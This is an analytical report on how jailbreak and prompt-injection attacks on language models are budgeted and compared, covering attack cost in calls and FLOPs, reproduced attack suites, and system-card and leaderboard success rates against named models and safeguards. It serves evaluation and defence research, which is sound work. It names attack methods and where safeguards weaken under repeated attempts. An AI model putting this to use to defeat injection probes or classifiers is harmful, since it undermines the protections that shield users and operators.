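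He et al. keep the target and attacker call counts separate. They call an attack efficient if no other attack uses fewer calls of one kind without using more of the other. At 60%, ReNeLLM, PAIR, TAP and Rainbow Teaming qualify, and at 90% only ReNeLLM and Rainbow Teaming do. Adding the counts would be wrong because the target count is a limit and the attacker count is an average. The attacker count also leaves out the filter model that ReNeLLM consults after each rewrite, so ReNeLLM makes more calls than the counts show.

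Other papers add the counts together. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) defines its query budget as the total number of calls to the target and attacker models per successful jailbreak. By that definition, TAP takes 26.4 queries and PAIR takes 35.3. These numbers aren't comparable with He and colleagues' averages, which exclude attacker calls and include failed goals.

### Counting computation instead of calls

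Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object to counting queries at all, because one step of one attack can cost far more than one step of another. They count floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual arithmetic steps in a computation, and report them in trillions (TFLOPs). A model with N parameters needs approximately

2 × N × L

operations to process L tokens (words or parts of words). Working backwards through the model, as some attacks do to find better text, costs about twice as much again.

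The cost of one step depends on the attack. JailBroken sends the request in one of several fixed templates, so a step consists of one response from the target and one verdict from the judge:

JailBroken = 2 × N(target) × L(response) + 2 × N(judge) × L(judge input)

PAIR adds the work of the attacker model:

PAIR = JailBroken + 2 × N(attacker) × L(attacker text)

Greedy Coordinate Gradient tests 128 candidate texts at every step and works backwards through the target once. The paper counts the backward work as three ordinary passes, to allow for some extra operations:

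Greedy Coordinate Gradient = (128 + 3) × 2 × N(target) × L(attack text) + JailBroken

For a target with 7 billion parameters, a 100-token attack text and a 250-token response, the first term is about 183 TFLOPs and the response takes 3.5 TFLOPs. Ehghaghi and colleagues count such a step and a JailBroken step as one query each.

The researchers ran each attack for up to ten steps on the 200 HarmBench goals, with ten repetitions. For each step limit they tested, from one to ten, they calculated the share of goals reached, which they call risk, and the average computation spent per goal. Plotting risk against computation gives a risk-compute curve, which they used to find the computation needed for 50% risk. They also calculated the average height of the curve divided by the computation spent, which measures how much risk an attacker gains per operation. The table gives the results for four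 open models.

| Model | GCG, 10 steps | PAIR, 10 steps | JailBroken, 10 steps | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% | PAIR, TFLOPs to 50% | JailBroken, TFLOPs to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 99% | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73% | 97% | 94% | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 98% | 86% | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 75% | 83% | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

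(GCG is Greedy Coordinate Gradient.)

On Qwen3-4B, the better attack depends on whether the budget is measured in queries or computation. PAIR is stronger after ten queries, with 98% risk to JailBroken's 86%, but it needs about 50% more computation than JailBroken to reach 50% risk. An attacker who was short of computing power and content with half the goals would therefore choose JailBroken. However, this is not a clean test of the two units, because the attacks reach 50% risk before ten queries, and JailBroken might have led at that earlier point by either measure.

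The computation figures also depend on things that matter little to an attacker. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters, and its work counts towards the cost of the attack. One response from Qwen2.5-0.5B costs about 0.3 TFLOPs at most, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs that JailBroken needed against that model went on judging. A real attacker who can recognise a useful answer by reading it doesn't pay this. (The paper gives the average judge input as 1,800 to 2,200 tokens, but then a single verdict would cost at least 29 TFLOPs, more than several of the totals it reports. The lengths may be in characters.)

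A larger target also looks more robust because each response takes more computation. Ehghaghi and colleagues report that Greedy Coordinate Gradient needed 20 times as much computation against Qwen2.5-7B as against the 0.5B version. Most of the formula for computation is proportional to the number of parameters, which rose about fifteenfold, so much of the increase would have occurred even if the larger model had been just as easy to break. The drop in the attack's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model was harder to break.

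Comparisons between models of the same size avoid this problem. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. Under PAIR, the original model was more robust at small amounts of computation but less robust at large amounts. Under Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the safety-trained version was easier to break at every amount of computation, probably because its training used adversarial requests in ordinary language rather than the odd strings this attack finds. These results are reliable for the three attacks and ten steps tested, and the same patterns appeared on JailbreakBench.

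### Which unit to use

He and colleagues give three reasons for measuring an attack's budget in calls to the target model. Every attack that works through a model's interface has to make these calls, whereas only some use an attacker model or run backward passes through the target. Providers also restrict access to the target, through rate limits, abuse detection and account suspensions. Finally, a tester can count calls exactly but can't know how many operations a closed model performs, because its size is secret.

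Ehghaghi and colleagues start from cryptography, where the measure of a system's strength is the work needed to break it. They argue that a defender only has to make attacks take more work than they are worth, not make them impossible. The number of operations doesn't depend on the hardware, and anyone who knows the hardware can convert that number into energy, time or money.

Counting calls to the target model leaves out any work an attacker does elsewhere. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed attack texts on Qwen2.5-0.5B with Greedy Coordinate Gradient and sent them to Qwen3-8B, where they achieved 15% of the HarmBench goals. This attack needs almost no calls to the larger model, but a count of operations would include the search on the smaller one. Neither count includes the hours that people spent writing templates, so CodeAttack's total is low in both. He and colleagues acknowledge that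 counting target calls also leaves out prompt length, the price of access and the manual work on templates, and that their protocol does not yet cover conversations.

Whether to measure the budget in computation or target calls depends on what limits the attacker. Someone attacking a downloaded open model pays for every operation and faces no account suspension, so computation is the natural limit. Someone attacking a hosted model pays the provider's price rather than the cost of the underlying computation, and risks detection with each call. Outsiders can measure target calls to a closed model but not the computation behind them, so calls are the better primary budget for closed models. A second column for attacker calls then covers at least part of the offline work. Combining everything into one number would lose information that readers need to assess a particular attacker.

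### Thirty attacks in one harness

Attacks have to run on the same system before their budgets can be matched. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, ICML 2026) used language models to turn 30 published jailbreaks into programs that share one interface. One model planned each program, a second wrote it and a third checked it against the attack's original paper. This took an average of 28 minutes per attack.

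The researchers checked each copy by running it under the original paper's conditions. The reproduced success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones, but this average understates the error because errors in opposite directions cancel. The typical error was 5.7 points, and individual results ranged from 16 points too low to 20 points too high. This is accurate enough to establish that an attack works, but not to rank two attacks whose success rates are a few points apart.

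Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using the same AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the judge. Success rates on GPT-5.1 ranged from 0% for six attacks to 94% for one, with a mean of 29.5%. A test with only one or two attacks could therefore have made that model look either robust or highly vulnerable, depending on the attacks chosen.

The shared system gives every attack the same goals, targets and judge, but not the same budget. Each attack keeps the settings from its own paper, which may allow one response per goal or dozens. This weakens one of the main findings, that the best type of search depends on the target. On GPT-5.1, attacks that draw independent variants succeeded 50.9% of the time and those that learn from the target's replies 26.8%, while on GPT-4 the rates were 45.0% and 71.5%. Within each type, the settings were the same on both models, so the reversal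 is evidence of a difference between the models. But unequal numbers of tries could explain the size of either gap. In the slides for their conference talk, Fang and colleagues leave choosing attacks under a budget to future work because they first wanted results comparable with the published ones.

Average success rates over a list of attacks are even harder to compare between studies. The mean success rate against the larger gpt-oss is 9% over Fang and colleagues' 30 attacks and 38.5% over He and colleagues' 11 attacks on HarmBench. The two studies used different attacks, requests, budgets and judges.

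### Tuning, and attacks designed for other budgets

Equal numbers of calls don't guarantee that each attack was set up equally well. Fang and colleagues built five of the attacks twice, once from the paper alone and once with the original code as a guide. The average success rate was 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. For one attack, the difference was 49 percentage points. Default values and formatting details missing from the paper can therefore change the success rate by more than the gap between two methods.

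The choice of attacker model has a similar effect. When He and colleagues replaced Qwen2.5-7B with Mistral-7B, which is about the same size, AutoDAN's average rate on HarmBench rose from 27.7% to 49.0%. The rates for most other attacks changed by 5 points or less. A much stronger attacker model might help the attacks that rely on one but would not help Best-of-N or templates, so the finding that simple attacks are competitive applies to attackers with small models.

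An attack can also lose because the budget doesn't suit its design. Greedy Coordinate Gradient normally runs for 500 steps, but Ehghaghi and colleagues gave it ten, so its 36% on Qwen3-4B comes from a search that had barely started. In the comparison by He and colleagues, PAIR ran as a single chain of up to 100 revisions, whereas Nguyen and colleagues ran it as five parallel chains of up to five. A chain that goes wrong early can waste most of its calls, and PAIR's curve does flatten after about ten. AutoDAN's settings, eight rounds of ten candidates, seem to let it use only about 80 of its 100 calls.

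Cutting an attack's budget can make it less successful. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the rewriting attack's success rate fell from 64% to 16% when they reduced it from five chains to one, which gave it fewer starting points as well as fewer tries. The attack also makes calls to rewrite and evaluate prompts, and a limit on target responses doesn't cover those calls.

The left end of a success-budget curve can be misleading when the runs were configured for a larger budget. The success rate at five calls reported by He and colleagues, for example, comes from runs configured for 100. AutoDAN-Turbo begins with warm-up rounds, which make sense with 100 calls, but an attacker who knew that only five were available would skip them. A tester has to configure an attack for five calls to find out what it can do within five.

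Researchers usually configure an attack by trying settings against a model, and the budget doesn't include those trial calls. Developers of a new attack have a reason to try more settings for their own method than for its rivals. He and colleagues report that their own attack averaged 70% at 20 calls against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with 35% for the best existing attack. They tested several versions of their attack on the same goals but ran each rival in only one configuration. This difference probably doesn't explain the 35-point lead, but it would be enough to explain a small one. A fair comparison would give every attack the same number of tuning calls, on goals that don't appear in the final test, and would report that number.

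### Why a whole curve is safer than one point

The budget at which a tester reports results can affect how useful extra calls seem. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) reports success rates for its new attack, JSB, at limits of 5, 10, 20 and 40 target calls. Across five open models, the average rate rose only slightly, from 84.4% at ten calls to 86.8% at 40, but against Claude Haiku 5.5 it rose from 14% at five calls to 31% at 40. The paper also reports 25% for TAP at 40 calls on Haiku, so comparing JSB at five calls with TAP at 40 would put TAP 11 points ahead, even though JSB does better when both have 40 calls.

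The value of extra queries also depends on the attack. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports very different gains from 100 queries against the same defence and Llama-3.1-8B target. The success rate of an attack that works through code rose from 4.7% at one query to 67.0% at 100, while that of an attack that alters characters rose by only 3.0 percentage points. A tester who tried only the second attack could have concluded that the defence holds up under repeated queries.

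Publishing the curve takes almost no extra work, since a log of 100 calls per goal already contains the result for every smaller limit. It also makes choosing a favorable budget after seeing the results harder. If one attack's curve is above another's at every budget, as ReNeLLM's is in He and colleagues' averages, the tester can call it stronger against those targets up to the largest budget tested. If the curves cross, the tester has to state the range of budgets over which each attack is stronger. In the same averages, TAP is ahead of Best-of-N below about 30 calls and behind it above 50.

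When two curves are close, the exact point where they cross means little because a rerun could move it. He and colleagues warn against reading small gaps at a single budget as a ranking. A difference that persists over a wide range of budgets is better evidence, but it is weaker than it looks because every point on a curve comes from the same goals and the same run. The only way to find out how much of the difference was due to chance is to repeat the whole attack.

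## What system cards disclose and how their figures change at a fixed budget

Researchers who compare attacks can set the budget themselves, but someone choosing between models usually has to work with the budgets in developers' documents. These budgets differ between developers and often between two tests in the same system card.

In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared the prompt-injection disclosures of four developers and found that no two matched. By its account, Anthropic covered four ways of using an agent, while OpenAI covered only connectors, which link a model to outside services. Google had moved its prompt-injection disclosures from its model card to a separate safety framework, and Meta had published no card for a closed model. Most of the figures below therefore come from Anthropic's cards, including several for its rivals' models.

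The highest rate VentureBeat found was also Anthropic's. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts to attack Opus 4.8, then its newest model, in a browser succeeded. Anthropic repeats this figure in its Sonnet 5 card and adds that the attackers, who had ten attempts per scenario, succeeded at least once in 81 of the 129 scenarios, or 63%. The success rate is therefore about twice as high over ten attempts as over one.

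### What Anthropic's cards state about each test

The table covers the prompt-injection tests in three system cards. Shade is an automated attacker from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models and runs public red-teaming competitions. ART and IPI are Gray Swan benchmarks.

| Card | Test | One attempt is | Attempts reported | Scenarios | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | ART | one stored attack | 1, 10, 100 | not stated | not stated |
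| | Coding | one try by Shade | 1, 200 | not stated | off |
| | Computer use | one try by Shade | 1, 200 | not stated | off and on |
| | Browser | one try by an adaptive attacker | 100 | not stated | off and on |
| Sonnet 5, June 2026 | ART | one stored attack | 1, 10, 100 | 19 | off for Claude |
| | IPI | one stored attack | 1, 10, 15 | 28 | off for Claude |
| | Live bug bounty | one attack by a person | no fixed number | 11 | off for Claude |
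| | Coding | one try by Shade | 200 | 40 | off and on |
| | Computer use | one try by Shade | 200 | 14 | off and on |
| | Browser | one red-teamer attack | 10 | 129 | off and on |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | IPI | one stored attack | 1, 10, 15 | 28 | off for Claude |
| | Coding, computer use, browser | as for Sonnet 5 | 200, 200, 10 | 40, 14, 129 | off and on |

The two 2026 cards improve on the older one by giving the number of scenarios and, for the last three tests, both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios the attacker reached. But none of the results tables for these tests gives a confidence interval. The only caveat in the notes under the tables is that the marking of the best scores ignores the margin of error.

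The Opus 4.5 card omits the number of scenarios, but readers can infer it from the reported rates. The coding rates at 200 attempts are 10.0%, 17.5%, 70.0% and 87.5%, all multiples of 2.5%, which fits 40 scenarios. The computer-use rates of 14.3%, 28.6%, 85.7% and 92.9% correspond to 2, 4, 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14. Both totals match those in the later cards.

The same arithmetic suggests that the column labeled "1 attempt" in the Opus 4.5 card holds the average success rate over all 200 attempts. The rate for coding with extended thinking is 0.3%, but a single success in 40 first attempts would give 2.5%. In computer use, the rate of 0.71% matches 20 successes in 2,800 attempts, or 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If Shade improved over the 200 attempts, its first attempt would have succeeded less often than the label implies.

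### How the two Gray Swan benchmarks define k

ART (Agent Red Teaming) measures the probability that an attacker succeeds within k attempts, where k is 1, 10 or 100. The attacks come from a competition in which thousands of people refined them against the models then available. Gray Swan kept a subset that had worked on several models. Because these attacks are stored, a high k represents an attacker who makes many attempts without adapting them to the model being tested.

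The Opus 4.5 card presents its ART results in two charts. One covers only indirect prompt injection, and the other adds direct injections and jailbreaks, which raised the attack success rate for every model. An Opus 4.5 rate quoted at 100 attempts is therefore ambiguous unless the quote identifies the chart.

Anthropic retired ART in 2026 because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores barely distinguished one model from the next. The replacement is the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which Gray Swan built with Anthropic, other developers, and the UK and US government institutes. It builds on the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described, with 28 new scenarios, including coding and computer use, and 1,130 stored attacks. Anthropic says it prefers IPI partly because the scenarios are more realistic and the benchmark gives more signal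 at low attempt counts.

The largest k also fell from 100 to 15. The new pool has about 40 attacks per scenario, too few for 100 different attempts. An ART rate at 100 attempts and an IPI rate at 15 therefore differ in attacks, scenarios and budget, so a lower IPI rate would not be evidence of progress.

Anthropic gives the following IPI results in the text of the Opus 5 card. The last column shows 1 − (1 − p)^15, where p is the one-attempt rate. This would be the 15-attempt rate if every scenario were equally hard. A dash means the one-attempt rate appears only in the card's chart.

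| Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 attempts, if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% | – |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% | – |

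GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate is about 15 times that of Opus 5 at one attempt and 10 times at 15 attempts. Opus 5's one-attempt rate of 0.2% is rounded, so the first ratio could be between 12 and 21. The ratio falls because Sol's weaknesses are more concentrated, so later attempts more often succeed in scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded. A developer could accurately quote whichever ratio suits it, and Anthropic quotes the smaller one.

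It also reports that one attempt against Sol succeeded more often (3.1%) than 15 attempts against Opus 5 (2.0%). The budgets are unequal, but the attacker had more attempts against Opus 5, so the comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion.

### How much the IPI comparison can support

Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and rivals' models through their public endpoints, which may include safeguards. Any hidden safeguards would normally have lowered the rivals' attack success rates, so their possible presence doesn't weaken the finding that Opus 5 did better than Sol. But it means readers can't attribute the difference to the models' training alone. The comparison also doesn't cover the products as people use them, since many of Anthropic's products add defences.

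The choice of attacks also affects the comparison. Competition participants wrote attacks specifically against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that the model's result isn't directly comparable. Sonnet 4.6 has the same problem in the Sonnet 5 card. GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 were not in the competition, so their results are a fairer test of how well old attacks transfer.

The differences among Claude models are less certain than the gap between them and Sol. The card doesn't state how often Anthropic sent each stored attack. If it sent each one once, 0.2% of the 1,130 attacks is about two successes, 0.5% is about six, and Sol's 3.1% is about 35. Chance could easily explain the difference between two and six, but it can't plausibly explain the difference between two and 35. This is therefore strong evidence that Opus 5 resists these attacks better than Sol, but evidence that it improved on Opus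 4.8 has to come mainly from other tests.

### The same models at one attempt and at 200

Shade's coding test, in which the attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, provides that evidence. The defence in the last two columns is a set of probes that inspect tool output and flag text that looks like an injected instruction before the model acts on it. The rows for Sonnet 4.6 come from the Sonnet 5 card, and the other rows appear either in both 2026 cards or only in the Opus 5 card.

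| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios reached | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios reached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, thinking | 0.56% | 13 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Opus 5, no thinking | 0.41% | 8 | 0.18% | 4 |
| Sonnet 5, thinking | 0.31% | 7 | 0.09% | 5 |
| Sonnet 5, no thinking | 0.29% | 6 | 0.13% | 5 |
| Mythos 5, thinking | 0.45% | 8 | 0.41% | 11 |
| Opus 4.8, thinking | 7.03% | 23 | 2.09% | 15 |
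| Opus 4.8, no thinking | 17.44% | 38 | 4.11% | 26 |
| Sonnet 4.6, thinking | 12.71% | 36 | 2.99% | 32 |
| Sonnet 4.6, no thinking | 45.26% | 40 | 8.70% | 40 |

With thinking on, Opus 4.8 was nearly 13 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 per attempt, but the attacker succeeded in only 1.8 times as many scenarios. Anthropic compares the per-attempt rates, which are more flattering to Opus 5. It also describes Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 as having rates in a narrow, low band, which is fair for one attempt. After 200 attempts, the attacker had succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios on Opus 5 and 7 on Sonnet 5. That is a wider gap, although with so few scenarios it could still be due to chance.

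From a per-attempt rate of 0.56%, the formula for equally hard scenarios predicts a 67% success rate within 200 attempts, but the actual rate was 32.5%. The Opus 4.5 card shows the same pattern. With extended thinking, the per-attempt rate is 0.3%, and the formula predicts 45%, while the reported rate is 10.0%. Without extended thinking, the per-attempt rate is 0.7%, and the formula predicts 75%, while the reported rate is 17.5%. A reader who applied the formula to the per-attempt rate alone would therefore overestimate a persistent attacker's success on these models, often by a factor of two or more.

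The probes on Sonnet 4.6 are the clearest case of a safeguard that looks strong at one attempt but does little or nothing at 200. Without thinking, they cut successful attempts by four-fifths, but the attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios with or without them. With thinking, they cut successful attempts by about three-quarters, but the number of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded fell only from 36 to 32. The attacker, Shade, had trained against Sonnet 4.6, so it was unusually well prepared for this model. On Opus 5, where each attempt was already unlikely to work, the probes cut both successful attempts and the number of scenarios by about two-thirds with thinking on.

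On Mythos 5, the share of successful attempts fell slightly with the probes, but the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded rose from 8 to 11. A filter that only flags suspicious text shouldn't make new scenarios vulnerable, so the increase is most likely due to chance differences between the two runs. Its size gives a rough idea of the noise in the other rows.

In computer use, the extra attempts mattered far less for Opus 5. With thinking on, Shade made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios and succeeded in 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%). All 15 successes were in one scenario, where 7.5% of attempts worked. At that rate, an attacker has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once within 50 attempts, so cutting the budget from 200 to 50 would hardly change the share of scenarios in which any attack succeeds, which was 1 of 14. But 14 scenarios are too few to estimate that share precisely.

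In the same test on Opus 4.8, Shade succeeded in 7.14% of attempts with thinking and 6.21% without, but it succeeded in 7 scenarios with thinking and 9 without. Thinking seems to make the model slightly less robust when measured by attempts and slightly more robust when measured by scenarios, but neither difference is large enough to rely on.

### Converting a rate to another budget

The coding figures give fairly narrow bounds on ASR at smaller budgets, even though the cards don't give the number of successes in each scenario. For Opus 5 with thinking, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts is 45 successes, which occurred in 13 scenarios. By the counting formula, ASR@10 is highest, at 5.3%, if those successes are spread as evenly as possible, with three or four in each of the 13 scenarios. It is lowest, at 3.6%, if 12 scenarios have one success each and the last has the other 33.

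For Opus 4.8 with thinking, about 562 successes in 23 scenarios give an ASR@10 between 10% and 42%. This range is wide, but it lies entirely above the range for Opus 5, so Opus 5 was more robust at ten attempts on these scenarios, however the successes were spread among them. The calculation assumes that the order of the 200 attempts doesn't matter. If Shade was still improving during the test, a fresh attacker with ten attempts would do worse than these ranges suggest.

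Converting to a larger budget is much less reliable. Suppose someone wants to know GPT-5.6 Sol's IPI rate at 100 attempts, to set it beside an old ART result. The published figures are 3.1% at one attempt and 20.0% at 15, and very different models of the scenarios fit both:

- About 22% of scenarios have a 14% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are unbreakable. The rate at 100 attempts is then 22%.
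- About 2% of scenarios fall every time, and the rest have a 1.4% chance per attempt. The rate at 100 attempts is then 75%.

These are the two extremes for independent attempts with fixed chances, so any figure between 22% and 75% is consistent with the data. At ten attempts, between the two published budgets, the same extremes give 17% and 14%. A reader can interpolate between published budgets with some confidence but can't extrapolate far beyond them.

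ASR@15 also limits the one-attempt rate, which can't exceed ASR@15 and is lowest when all scenarios are equally hard. Sol's ASR@15 of 20.0% implies a one-attempt rate between 1.5% and 20.0%. The published rate, 3.1%, is near the bottom of that range.

Some published figures are averages over repeated tries and can hardly be converted to a success rate at a fixed number of queries. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic reports how often the model refused 61 malicious requests while working as a coding agent. It sent each request ten times, and Opus 5 refused 89% of the time. These were ordinary harmful requests, not optimised attacks, but the counting problem is the same. The remaining 11% is about 67 of 610 responses. They could all come from seven requests, or every one of the 61 requests could have succeeded at least once. The share of requests that a user could get through in ten tries is therefore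 between 11% and 100%, and Anthropic has the data to publish the exact number.

### What zero successes in 129 browser scenarios rule out

Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards, called auto mode, combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In the Opus 5 card's browser test, no attack succeeded against the model with auto mode on, with or without thinking, in 129 scenarios with ten attempts each.

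If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of browser attacks of this kind, zero successes would put ASR@10 below 2.3% with 95% confidence. The limit for a single attempt is also 2.3%, because a few scenarios might be ones where the attack succeeds every time. It would drop to 0.23% only if all scenarios were equally hard. The result is much weaker evidence about an attacker with 100 attempts, for whom it rules out only a success rate above 21%.

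Nor does the result rank the models. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 also had no successes against them with auto mode, and Opus 4.8 had one in 1,290 attempts in each thinking mode. The test separates these models only when the safeguards are off:

| Model, thinking on | Successful attempts | Scenarios reached | Scenarios reached, with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
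| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

Attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded in 71 scenarios without auto mode and in none with it, so nearly all of its measured protection came from auto mode rather than the model. The model accounts for much more of Opus 5's protection. Although both models reached zero with safeguards, an attacker who found a way around them would probably succeed more often against Mythos 5.

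A program checked whether each injection had worked, which avoids most of the judging errors that accumulate with an automated grader. Anthropic also selected scenarios in which the agent always saw the attack. Both choices make the test stricter. But Anthropic doesn't state in the card whether the red teamers revised their attacks with auto mode switched on. If they wrote the attacks against unprotected models, the zeros were measured with replayed attacks, and the results of Nasr and colleagues suggest that adaptive attackers would do better.

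The card also has no success rate for the many people who use Claude Cowork without auto mode. Anthropic ran the test in Cowork, which always has the probes on, but left out the setting with probes and no auto mode so that it could compare the bare model with its safest configuration.

In the older Opus 4.5 card, Shade never succeeded against the model in computer use with extended thinking, and Anthropic described the benchmark as fully saturated. Because the benchmark has only 14 scenarios, this result rules out only an ASR@200 above 19%. Without extended thinking, Shade succeeded in 4 of them.

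### Live attacks on several developers' models

Stored attacks favour models released after the attacks were collected. The Sonnet 5 card describes a one-week bug bounty that partly avoids this problem, because expert red teamers attacked several developers' models directly. They competed for prizes in 11 new scenarios and did not know which model they were attacking.

The share of unique attacks that succeeded was 0.19% for both Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, 1.41% for Sonnet 4.6, 3.08% for GPT-5.5 and 6.66% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The highest rate for any model was 14.29%. As in the IPI benchmark, the Claude models had no extra protection, while the others ran in their production configuration.

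These are per-attempt rates, and Anthropic doesn't report how many of the 11 scenarios were successfully attacked on each model, so readers can't convert the rates to ASR@k. Each red teamer could also submit at most one successful attack per scenario and model. A participant who succeeded early added one success and few failures, but one who never succeeded could add any number of failures, so the rate depends partly on how long unsuccessful participants kept trying.

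GPT-5.5 had a higher attack success rate than Sonnet 5 in both the bounty and the IPI benchmark, which is useful evidence because the two used different attacks and scenarios. Its rate was 16 times Sonnet 5's in the bounty and 3.5 times at 15 attempts in the benchmark. The attempt budget probably explains part of that difference, since ratios between success rates tend to shrink as the number of attempts, k, grows.

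Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 had the same overall attack success rate, but their rates differed by scenario. In coding, 0.1% of attacks succeeded on Sonnet 5 and 0.41% on Opus 4.8. In tool use, 0.35% succeeded on Sonnet 5 and 0% on Opus 4.8. The coding rates are more informative than the overall rate for a company that deploys only a coding agent. Opus 5 had no such comparison at release because Anthropic was still setting up its bounty.

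### Equal budgets from outside testers

FAR.AI's jailbreak leaderboard tests every developer's model with the same number of attacks. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), each of four models was tested with 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones. Of these 1,500 attacks, 448 were universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

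FAR.AI converts this into money. Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI puts the cost on the other two models above $14,200, the amount spent without finding one. That claim is slightly too strong, because a search that spent $14,200 would still fail about 37% of the time if the true average cost were exactly that amount. The usual 95% lower bound on the average cost is a third of the money spent, or about $4,700. That is still about 80 times the cost on Grok 4.5, but the spending alone doesn't establish the hundredfold difference in the headline.

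The counts of expert-guided attacks do support a difference of that size. On Grok 4.5, 500 attacks produced 385 universal jailbreaks, or 77%. A count of zero in 500 rules out a rate above 0.6%, which is nearly 130 times lower. This calculation assumes the 500 attacks are independent, but experts who build on a successful technique will produce many related ones.

GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all 1,500 of these jailbreaks, but according to Anthropic's figures, an attacker has a 20% chance of hijacking it within 15 prompt injections. These results are compatible because a universal jailbreak has to work on most requests in an area of misuse, while a prompt injection succeeds if it hijacks a single action. A buyer who saw only one of the results would be missing important information about the model's robustness.

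For prompt injection, the broadest comparison at one budget is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that Gray Swan launched in late 2026 with 17 benchmarks and 78 model reports. Gray Swan's researchers write the benchmarks and run each new release on them. They keep the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them.

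iAfrica, retelling a TechCrunch report, gives the extremes of the tracker's prompt-injection results. Within 15 attacks, Google's Gemini 4 Argon was compromised 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It lists these numbers simply as success rates, so a reader who starts there could take 2.3% for the chance that one attack works.

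UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often* specifies that the 15 attacks are all different, which makes the budget more demanding than 15 copies of one text. If attempts are independent, the rates imply that a single attack succeeds against Nemotron at least 17% of the time and against Gemini 4 Argon at most 2.3% of the time, so these two models would rank in the same order at one attempt. The 0.2-point difference between the two Gemini models is too small to rank them.

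The tracker uses different budgets for different attacks. For chemical and biological weapons, Gray Swan reports the chance that a jailbreak succeeds in one attempt, for 54 models. The rate for chemical misuse is 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra. If anything, jailbreaks should get the larger budget, since a jailbreaker can retry more easily than someone who plants text in a web page.

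The choice could affect the ranking. At 15 independent attempts, the 5.7% could become anything from 5.7% to 59%, and the 1.4% could become 1.4% to 19%. These ranges overlap, so the single-attempt figures don't show which model would better resist a persistent user. iAfrica reports that the tracker found these safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, which is a good reason to report repeated-attempt results beside single-attempt ones.

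Gray Swan has commercial ties to some of the developers it ranks. It supplies Anthropic's test tools and created 12 of the tracker's benchmarks with Nvidia. It says it funds the public evaluations itself and controls the findings. An Nvidia model came last on prompt injection, which is at least some evidence that Nvidia didn't get favorable treatment from the partnership.

### Which published figures can be compared

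The limits above sort the main pairs of figures as follows.

| Pair | Comparable? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, coding, 200 attempts | Yes | Same scenarios, attacker and budget |
| Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI, 15 attempts | Yes, as tested | Sol may have had extra safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, tracker, 15 attacks | Yes | One tester and one budget |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, coding, 10 attempts | After conversion | The published counts set limits that don't overlap |
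| ART at 100 attempts and IPI at 15 | No | Different attacks and scenarios, and too large a gap in budget |
| Bug bounty and IPI | No | The bounty has no rate per scenario |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, browser | No | Different budgets, success rates and judges |
| Opus 4.5 and Opus 5, coding, 200 attempts | No | The attacker changed |

In the Opus 4.5 browser test, an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment, and Anthropic divided successes by the number of injections the agent encountered. A language model judged the results, and Anthropic says it may have flagged some failed attacks as successes. The later test allows ten attempts, divides successes by all attempts, and uses a program as the judge. Even if the earlier result could be converted perfectly from 100 attempts to ten, the two tests would still differ in their denominators and judges.

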